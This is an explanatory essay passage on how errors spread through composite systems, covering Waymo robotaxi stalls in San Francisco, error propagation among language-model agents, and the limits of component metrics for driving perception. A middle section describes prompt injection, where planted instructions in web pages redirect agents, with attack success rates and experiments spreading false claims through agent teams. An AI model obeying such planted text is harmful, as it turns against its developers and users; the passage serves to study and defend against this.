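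By the company's own account, the requests did overload the staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) likewise describes a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog. Asking for help is a sensible fallback for one car, but hundreds of cars were relying on the same limited staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so recognising them was mostly not the problem. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment as a precaution and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet. The Voice of San Francisco quotes a Waymo product director who told city supervisors that the scale of the blackout, together with the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals, presented a unique challenge.

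Waymo acknowledged at a March 2026 hearing that the surge also slowed the hotline emergency services use to have a car moved, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stationary Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. The outage had also made clear streets more important, because 911 calls were about 40% above average and calls to the fire department were up 58%.

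The surge in demand on remote staff, which Waymo dates to about 5 p.m., cannot explain every stoppage. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic. The power cut also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company began returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA's summary misreports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is impossible with 829 cars. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some caused by congestion and other ordinary traffic conditions. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and SFMTA estimates that up to 64 required someone to retrieve the car. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars from 2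 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but considers its records incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency.

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests arrived, how long the replies took or how many cars each remote employee was covering. At the March hearing, it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how many more employees would have prevented the backlog.

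The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send confirmation requests less often. This should reduce the staff's workload, but it leaves more decisions to software that all the cars share.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

The next large breakdown followed a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge that drew more than 100,000 people. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in the traffic afterwards, while the company said "several" vehicles were disrupted. According to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie, summarised in Chang's *Executive Director's Report* (2026), the cars obstructed traffic despite advance coordination with the city, and some had to be towed after their batteries ran down.

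The cause is not public. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Lurie's letter, which describes cars that "struggled to navigate" growing traffic and crowds and then became immobilised in travel lanes. This fits a perception failure, a cautious response to people on all sides, or cars that had nowhere to go. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF, unplanned road closures.

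Human support may have failed as well. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle researcher, told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. This resembles the December backlog, but Koopman was explaining how such a failure can happen. Nobody has published evidence that the cars lost their connection or waited in a queue. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety workers did not work as designed. If so, people at the scene might also have been unable to move the cars.

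Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit* (2026) argues that the crowd was too large for the transport system. The city's transit agency recorded 41,000 more boardings than on the previous Fourth of July, and journeys took two to three times as long as usual. The crowd may have caused the initial congestion, and the stranded cars may have made it worse. Separating the two effects would require a record of when each car stopped and whether the road ahead was clear.

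### The floods of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. On Oak Street, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several of the company's cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

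The car on Oak Street may well have recognised the water. Stopping before water of unknown depth is a reasonable precaution, and the harm came from where the car stopped. It may instead have misjudged a lane that was safe to use. The public reports do not show which happened, whether the car asked for remote help, or how long it waited. Earlier in the year, Waymo cars in San Antonio had driven into deeply flooded streets because of what Barmann calls a glitch. A software change that makes the fleet more cautious about water could reduce that danger but leave more cars stopped in traffic, although nobody has shown that this happened in San Francisco.

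Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that, before the next storm, the company and Lurie announced a pause from 23 November because of the Thanksgiving forecast. Passengers still lost the whole service at once, but this time the cars were off the road before the rain could strand them.

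## How errors spread between language-model agents

Language-model agents can pass mistakes to one another because one agent's answer becomes part of another agent's input. The robotaxis in San Francisco, by contrast, got stuck together because they shared software and support staff, not because one car passed its mistake to the next. An *agent* here is a language model with a role, such as "researcher" or "reviewer", and often with tools such as web search. A *workflow* determines which agents run, in what order, and whose messages each agent reads.

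Suppose four agents work in a chain to produce software. The first writes the requirements, the second designs the program, the third writes the code, and the fourth reviews it. The first agent reads an old web page and writes that customer records are in a database the company has since replaced. The designer plans the program around that database, and the programmer writes code to query it. The reviewer compares the code with the plan, finds that they match, and approves the code.

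Agents pass the false statement along as ordinary text, so a sentence about the wrong database looks just like a sentence about the right one. The statement can also change form as it spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as having *adopted* a false claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it. The programmer's query counts as adoption even if the code never states where the records are. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. The claim may be false about the world, or it may misreport the documents and messages the agent received.

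### Planted instructions

An attacker can start such a chain through *prompt injection*, putting instructions into text that a model will process, such as hidden text on a web page. The model receives its developer's instructions and the page's contents as one stream of text, and may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The agent that reads the page may repeat the planted instruction in its report, or follow it and pass on the result. The next agent then receives the text from another agent in the same workflow, with nothing to show that it originated on an outside web page.

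How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from August. Attacks sent directly through the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in content that agents process succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two other versions of the model. The higher figures are more relevant to workflows, where agents spend much of their time reading outside content and each other's messages.

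Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did somewhat better in a different test. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. They never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to attacks like those tested. Similarly, the software developer Willison (2026) notes that 6,000 failed attempts in another test don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

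The same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that single attempts to attack Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in a coding environment, or 2.09% with extra safeguards, but puts the figure for a browser at about 31% before safeguards. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, a single attempt against the older Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, while at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others.

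All these rates are component-level metrics for the first agent that reads the planted text.

### Errors given to one agent or to all of them

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six kinds of workflow, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh, on questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. They made small, fluent changes to the agents' source text, such as substituting a wrong date or name. The altered text went to every agent that read the shared input in some runs and to only one agent in others.

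Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error reached all the agents, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it reached one. The drop was probably smaller with one because the other agents still had the correct text and could contradict the altered version. Adding agents gives little protection if they all have the same wrong date.

A more accurate model was not necessarily more robust. Of the three Qwen models tested, the largest, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in every workflow when nothing had been altered, but an error in the shared input still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. The workflow also made a large difference. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a few rounds of feedback. These teams were weak even without an error,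 so stronger models may respond differently.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's responses

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread from measurements of the individual agents. Their method, called REPA, works as follows:

1. Run the workflow twice on the same question, once with the original text and once with the altered text.
2. Have a separate language model compare the two runs. For each agent, it scores how much the input changed and how much the output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.
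3. Fit two matrices for each agent. A predicts the change in the agent's input from the changes in the source text and in the messages it receives. M predicts the change in its output from the change in its input.
4. For a new question, measure only the change at the point where the error enters, and calculate the rest in the order in which the agents run.

The calculation for each agent is

input change = A × (source change and upstream output changes)

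output change = M × input change

where the upstream changes are themselves predictions. The predicted change in the final answer is then a sum over all the routes an error can take, and the contribution of each route is the product of the factors along it.

Suppose there is only one kind of error. A planner passes on 0.8 of any change in its input to each of two researchers, and each researcher passes on 0.5 of what it receives. Half of each researcher's change reaches the writer's input, and the writer passes on 0.9 of that. Each route contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the final answer should change by 0.36 times as much as the planner's input. If one researcher checked its facts and passed on only 0.1, the total would drop to 0.216.

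The model is simple enough to fit from about 100 measurements per agent, but it cannot represent a majority vote because it assumes that two errors have twice the effect of one. In a majority vote among three answers, one wrong answer changes nothing, while two change the result.

Yu and colleagues compared REPA with three estimators that go straight from the source error to the final answer. They ranked experimental conditions by how strongly errors spread, and also measured the average difference between the predicted and observed scores. The table gives the range over the three Qwen models:

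| Estimator | Rank correlation with measured spread | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for everything | 0.04–0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| One factor for each kind of error | 0.09–0.44 | 0.26–0.28 |
| One matrix from source to final answer | 0.36–0.58 | 0.25–0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83–0.85 | 0.22–0.24 |

REPA was far better at ranking the conditions, with an average correlation of 0.84, but only slightly better at predicting the size of the change. An average error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. In a further test across ten subjects, the error varied widely. Questions about DNA gave an average error of 0.02 and a rank correlation of 0.93, whereas questions about photosynthesis gave 0.39 and 0.82.

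The gain in ranking may also be partly due to the choice of estimators for comparison. REPA accounts for where the error enters the workflow, while the simpler estimators used one fit for all entry points. They therefore could not distinguish an error given to every agent from an error given to one, a difference that greatly affected accuracy. A fairer comparison would include an estimator with a separate factor for each entry point. The scoring model's input also included a description of the intended error, with an instruction to ignore it, but the description may still have influenced the scores.

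The researchers used a related method to trace a failure back to the agent responsible. They took the decline in each agent's work, subtracted the part that declines upstream would explain, and blamed the agent with the largest remainder. This identified a disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method based only on how much each agent's own work had changed. However, the disabled agent was always the first in the workflow, so always blaming the first agent would have found it every time.

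A repair test gives better evidence because its faults were in different places. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent the method selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact workflow's 32%.

### A false claim as an infection

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t. An upstream agent that holds the claim passes it on with probability β per round, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. Then

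s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The rest is the chance that it did not hold the claim and picks it up from at least one of the others. With β = 0.3, an agent that reads three agents who all hold the claim adopts it with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

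While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

βρ(A) > δ

Here A is the matrix that records which agents read which, and ρ(A) is its *spectral radius*, roughly the factor by which the number of possible routes grows with each step. If five agents all read each other, every route can continue to four others, so ρ(A) is 4. If four agents communicate only through a fifth, routes fan out to four agents and then return to one, so their number grows by an average factor of √4 = 2 per step. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, a false claim would spread in the first arrangement, where βρ(A) is 0.4 and exceeds δ, and die out in the second, where βρ(A) is only 0.2.

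This threshold can mislead when agents are arranged in a one-way chain. Every route through a chain ends, so ρ(A) is 0 and the threshold predicts no growth. Yet adoption reached 92% in Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain. This does not contradict the threshold, which concerns whether a claim keeps multiplying as messages circulate. In a chain, the claim only has to pass each agent once to reach the final answer. The researchers call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

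The model's curves closely matched the observed ones, but this is weak evidence for the model. For each workflow shape, the researchers fitted two parameters to only four points on a curve. They also started the model with the same adoption probability for every agent, so the fit did not test whether a claim's entry point matters. The claim was a random codeword, and any agent that repeated it counted as infected. An agent has little reason to doubt or delete a codeword, which may explain why the fitted δ never exceeded 0.025.

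Their experiments with meaningful claims are more informative. They put a false notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of the first agent to work on the task. In five of six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, an average of 89.2% had. Including a reviewer in the team did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

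Errors in standing instructions are unusually likely to spread, however, because models are trained to follow those instructions. A plain false claim inserted as an ordinary message hardly ever reached the final product in most settings, although it did so in 46.7% of tasks in the worst one. Attackers who made the claim look more credible succeeded in 85 to 100% of tasks in most settings. A claim's apparent credibility may therefore matter as much as the structure of the workflow.

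The spread also depended on where the claim entered. In two workflows with a hub, a false claim planted in the hub infected all the agents, so an error there resembles an error in the shared input. When the claim was planted in one of the other agents, the infection rate was only 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other, because the claim could spread only if the hub adopted it first.

Detecting a false claim did little good unless the system also blocked it. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, checks them, and sends false ones back for correction. On average across the attacks and three frameworks they tested, the filter kept the planted claim out of the final product in at least 89% of runs. When they kept the checking but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

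### When a chain reduces errors

Passing an answer from agent to agent can also remove mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 short chains of agents on ten subjects, from the Roman Empire to machine learning. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims and used reference facts and a judging model to score them, with higher scores meaning less support.

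In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The receiving agent corrected 35.2% of the claims and made another 19.4% less wrong. It left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% of them worse.

But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents, and a single agent working alone scored 0.792. The agents deleted 11.4% of the claims and wrongly "corrected" another 3.8%, which probably explains part of the drop. The score is an average over the claims that remain, so an agent can improve it by leaving out a true statement that the reference facts do not support. A vaguer answer can contain fewer unsupported claims but also fewer facts.

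The order of the models also explains some of the improvement. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 over all its answers, exactly the average for first agents, and Llama-3-70B averaged 0.272, exactly the score of the last agents in the longer chains. GPT-5.3 therefore seems always to have gone first in the main experiment, and Llama always last. The score could fall simply because Llama writes more cautious answers than GPT-5.3.

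A smaller experiment with all six orders helps separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better), so the last model matters. But GPT-5.3 did better at the end of a chain than at the start, where it scored 0.418, which suggests that reading earlier answers also helped.

Jamshidi and colleagues found that errors diminished under fairly favourable conditions. The models made the mistakes themselves, every agent could see the original question, and each could rewrite the whole answer. In the infection experiments, by contrast, somebody had given the agents a false claim to rely on. Jamshidi and colleagues announced tests with deliberately inserted errors and with chains of five and seven agents but give no results, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold under either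 change.

### The seventeen-fold figure

The best-known figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. *Independent* agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. *Centralised* teams report to a coordinator that checks their work, *decentralised* teams debate with each other, and *hybrid* teams do both. Each single agent and each team had the same total reasoning budget.

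The paper's introduction states that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot be a ratio of failed tasks, although many readers will take it as one.

The 17.2 and 4.4 come from *execution traces*, the records of what the agents wrote while they worked. Kim and colleagues used the amount of text in these records to estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. They put the corresponding rise in task errors at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The table sets the trace factor beside the average success rates, with error ratios calculated from those averages:

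| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Task errors relative to one agent | Trace factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Most of these ratios are slightly below the range the researchers give, perhaps because they averaged differently. Either way, only the independent teams did clearly worse than a single agent overall. Decentralised teams solved the most tasks even though they had a higher trace factor than the centralised and hybrid teams.

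The trace factor is also hard to interpret. It is highest for independent agents, which exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in the researchers' separate count of error types.

The factor also did not significantly predict performance. In a statistical model of 260 combinations of language model, team and task set, its own effect had a p-value of 0.658, and its interaction with the number of tools had a p-value of 0.332. (Results below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.) Its interaction with how well a single agent did on the task had a p-value of 0.022, but this was no longer significant after a correction for testing many effects at once. Spreading errors may still harm performance, because the factor has one fixed value for each arrangement, whatever the task, so the statistical model can hardly separate its effect from everything else that differs between the arrangements.

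Whether a team helped depended much more clearly on the type of task. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, probably because several agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, single agents solved 56.8%, centralised teams 28.2% and independent ones 17.0%. Each step in this task depends on the previous one, and the teams often divided the work unnecessarily. In one example, a single agent found a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. Such a team can use up its budget on messages and fail even if no agent makes a false statement.

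## Why component measurements do not add up to a system measurement

In the stop-sign experiment, attacks succeeded in up to 71% of frames, but the car still stopped. In the Minecraft example, a team could fail even though no agent made a false statement. The components' scores predicted neither outcome, for several separate reasons. A better score for each component would address only some of them.

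### Scores that count every error the same

The standard score for an object detector, *average precision*, combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real objects that it detects. Every object has the same weight, so missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course (example from Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*).

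Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the most misleading cases. They edited the list of detected cars directly, without using a camera image, in five simulated driving scenarios with two planners:

1. Delete one car from the detections for the whole run, and note whether the planner then causes a collision.
2. If it does, shorten the gap in the detections until it is barely long enough to cause the collision.
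3. Restore some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and angle. Keep a change only if the detection score rises and the collision still happens.

They used the nuScenes detection score, named after a set of driving recordings. It combines average precision with the accuracy of each detected box and equals 1 for perfect detection. In a left-turn scenario, the search ended with 389 of 390 detections present, an average position error of 6 centimetres, a score of 0.98 and a collision. Most of the error sequences scored higher than 99% of the results of a leading detector on real recordings. (Simple lane-following was harder to break. There, the best sequence missed 148 of 475 detections and scored 0.81.)

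Even with an average error of 6 centimetres over 389 detections, 20 of them could be off by more than a metre. The errors clustered at the moments when the car was close to another vehicle.

Most errors that score about as high as the ones that caused collisions are probably harmless, because when Sadeghi and colleagues changed the error sequences at random, collisions soon became rarer while the scores stayed high. They had also tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. Even ignoring the tuning, that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%. They could not calculate how often the errors that caused collisions would occur on the road, and they did not look for images that would make a real detector produce them.

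### Scores that use a planner

One response is to score a detector by how much its errors change a plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the objects around it. They run the network twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the predictions:

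score = Σₜ KL( P(position at t | true objects) ‖ P(position at t | detected objects) )

The planner-based score uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, to measure how much detection errors change the planner's prediction. A false pedestrian on the pavement hardly changes the prediction, but a false car directly ahead changes it a lot. Researchers showed people pairs of error sets on which this score and the nuScenes score disagreed about the danger. People sided with the planner-based score in 79% of 730 responses, although some of their comments suggest that they had misunderstood the task.

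A stricter test is whether such scores predict driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and let each one drive 36 routes. Their planner-based scores measured the distance between the plan made from true objects and the plan made from detected ones. The table gives the strength of each score's correlation with the results:

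| Detector score | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the plans' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-based scores did worse than the ordinary ones, probably because the distance a plan moves does not show whether the change is harmless or dangerous. Braking for a phantom and failing to brake for a person can move the plan by the same number of metres. The ranking is uncertain because, with 16 detectors, the gap between 0.85 and 0.78 could easily be chance, and the study used only one planner. Half of the detectors were also earlier versions of the other half, saved halfway through training, and such a wide range of quality makes almost any sensible score correlate with driving performance.

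These correlations are compatible with the collisions that Sadeghi and colleagues reported. A detector that makes more errors overall usually makes more harmful ones too, so a score that weights all errors equally can rank detectors quite well. But a detector with a good score can still make a rare sequence of small errors that causes a crash.

Planner-based scores also depend on the planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues that they require a trained planner and that their size is hard to interpret. Kaul and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating the braking each error would call for. In one recording, a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, and responding to it would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The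 share depends on the thresholds chosen, and the researchers say that their measures cannot replace closed-loop tests.

A planner can also show where an error would matter before anyone knows whether one exists. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues insert hypothetical objects into a scene and record which positions would change the car's action. Their system then examines those parts of the image at high resolution, along with the detections that led to the current action. On three datasets, it chose the same action as high-resolution processing of the whole frame in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

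Even a score based on actions can be misleading if it weights all frames equally, because most frames require no braking. On nuScenes, Pham Cong and colleagues' low-resolution pass chose the same action as the high-resolution pass in 92.7% of frames. But only 31.4% of its braking episodes were necessary, compared with 61.1% for the high-resolution pass.

### Parts that adapt to each other's errors

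Suppose a camera model overestimates every distance by 10%, and engineers tune the planner until the car stops in the right place. The planner now in effect divides every distance by 1.1. If the engineers later correct the camera model, the planner treats an object 33 metres away as if it were 30, and the car brakes too early.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe this problem from their experience at Google. They call the general rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything" because a model that learns from several signals adjusts its use of each one to all the others. Engineers call this dependence *entanglement*.

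Language models cause the same problem when a prompt suits the behavior of one version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept the prompt the same and measured how often a newer model lost an ability that its predecessor had. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 gave a regression rate of 22.6%. The rate depended heavily on the prompt, as moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini gave 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

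Retuning the planner would fix the camera-distance problem, but retraining does not always help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that improves one model on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later model. The following example uses one of the paper's mechanisms, with numbers added.

Making one component more accurate can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose a car meets 100 things on the road, of which 70 are real obstacles, 20 are shadows and 10 are clouds of steam. Model A mistakes shadows for obstacles and is right 80 times. Model B mistakes steam for obstacles and is right 90 times. A third model learns to brake only when both report an obstacle, and it is right all 100 times. Engineers then replace A with a version that recognises shadows but mistakes steam for obstacles.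 The new A is right 90 times, but it always gives the same answer as B. No rule based on their two answers can separate steam from obstacles, so even after retraining, the third model is right at most 90 times, down from 100.

Wu and colleagues also found that improving one component can make a realistic system worse. In their system, a stereo camera's depth model feeds separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. They lowered the depth model's test error from 1.28 to 1.21 by training it in a new way, then retrained the detectors. Average precision for cars still fell, from 39.9 to 38.8 with one detector design and from 33.6 to 32.8 with another. For pedestrians, it fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the first design and hardly changed with the second.

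The researchers attribute the drops for cars to the new training, which favoured accuracy at short range, while most cars were far away. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where depth estimates had probably improved, but the detectors' training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, better depth estimates helped both designs, but the first design still scored 34.2, no better than its original 34.4. The drops for cars are small enough to be training noise. The experiment also ended at detection, so it does not show how a car would have driven.

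### Worst cases that multiply

Suppose engineers know the most by which each stage can magnify an error. If stage i can multiply an error by at most Lᵢ, then for a chain of five

final error ≤ L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × L₄ × L₅ × initial error

If each of five successive stages can triple an error, the whole system can multiply it by at most 3⁵ = 243. A 10-centimetre error in an object's position could then grow to about 24 metres, a limit too loose to be useful in a lane a few metres wide.

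The true growth is usually far smaller, because the error that grows most in one stage seldom grows most in the next. Suppose an error has one part along the road and one part across it. Some stages triple the part along the road and shrink the part across it to a third, while others do the reverse. Either kind of stage can triple an error, but applying one after the other leaves every error unchanged. Five stages that alternate between the two kinds can therefore make an error at most three times as large.

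The bound can also be infinite. A planner that brakes when an object is inside the lane and drives on when it is outside can change its decision after an arbitrarily small change in position, so it has no finite L. Measured values of L may also be too low, because an error in one stage can give the next stage inputs unlike those engineers used to measure its L.

Multiplying typical growth factors instead of worst-case ones gives more realistic numbers but no guarantee. Yu and colleagues' method for language-model workflows does this, and it predicted the size of the final change poorly even with factors fitted to observed runs.

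### Tasks without an exact specification

Engineers can prove things about a large program by relying on exact statements about its parts. For example, a sorting routine returns the same items in ascending order, and a programmer can rely on that without knowing how the routine works. Engineers have no such statement for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Sculley and colleagues observe that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary code.

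Test sets use conventions in place of the specification. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a detected car counted as correct if its box and the true box shared at least 70% of their combined volume. The limit for pedestrians was 50%. Neither limit is based on how much room a car needs to stop. If a box is the right size and displaced only along its length, it can be up to 79 centimetres off for a 4.5-metre car and still count as correct. For a pedestrian whose box measures 60 centimetres from front to back, a detection more than 20 centimetres off counts as a miss.

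A statement about a system can be exact if it compares the system with another model instead of with the world. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that for certain planners, under conditions that real images meet only approximately, their method chooses exactly the same action as high-resolution processing of the whole frame. But full-frame processing also makes mistakes. On one dataset, only 33.6% of its braking episodes were necessary, and it missed nearly half of the episodes in which braking was necessary. An interface contract, which limits the errors a component may make, also allows an exact analysis of everything after the component, but someone still has to show that the component stays within the limit.

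### Failures that are hard to trace

Engineers who know that a system failed still have to find out which part to change. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, a language model writes possible captions from the list, and a third model picks the best one. All three contributed to a caption that mentioned a blender that was not there. The first model had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had written an implausible sentence around it, and the third model had chosen that sentence.

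Nushi and colleagues therefore paid people to correct one model's output at a time and measured how much the final captions improved. Correcting the list of objects improved the captions by 18%, correcting the language model's output by 3%, and correcting the choice of caption by 27%. The designers had expected the list of objects to matter more than the choice of caption. A correction could also make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, people removed a computer that wasn't in the picture from the list. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses, so it generated a caption about a person instead.

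The component that causes the most failures may be a poor place for a repair. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, tested a shop assistant made of four language-model steps. They replaced each step's output with a stronger model's answer and found that the step that chooses a software tool was the largest source of failures. They then added five examples of corrected mistakes to that step's prompt, and the assistant got worse with two of three language models and hardly changed with the third. Adding examples to the first step, which rewrites the customer's request, gave better results with all three, though the improvement over no repair was not statistically significant.

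Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps had adapted to the usual errors of the step that chooses tools. This is doubtful, because nobody had trained the steps together. The five examples may instead have made that step choose worse tools.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing a map of causes and effects before anything goes wrong. Their example is a company that predicts which customers are likely to leave and sends them offers. If the ranking of offers suddenly changes, engineers consult three kinds of diagram:

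- The **system view** shows how features, predictions and decisions depend on each other, and identifies the responsible team.
- A **subsystem view** shows the steps inside one part, along with settings such as the model version or the age of the data, and helps to find the faulty step.
- The **environment view** shows causes outside the system, such as a change in the customers' ages.

At each stage, the method tests whether a quantity changed because its causes changed or because its relation to those causes changed. Suppose that young customers use the service ten times a month and older ones four times, and that the share of young customers falls from 50% to 20%. Average use should then fall from 7 to 5.2. If the records show that drop, the change in age explains all of it. If average use falls to 5.2 while half of the customers are still young, something else has changed, perhaps a program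 that no longer counts every visit.

The proposal is a research plan that Leest and colleagues have not yet evaluated. Its answers can only be as good as the map, and in some cases the procedure ends without identifying a cause. Because the procedure compares distributions over periods such as weeks, it suits a gradual decline in a business system better than a single crash.

### Training the whole system at once

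Many of these difficulties arise because engineers train and test the parts separately. An *end-to-end* system instead uses one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. Its supporters can fairly claim two advantages. Training adjusts every part to reduce the error in the final path, rather than to raise a separate score that has little to do with driving. The parts also adapt to each other as they train, so one cannot improve in a way that the others have had no chance to use.

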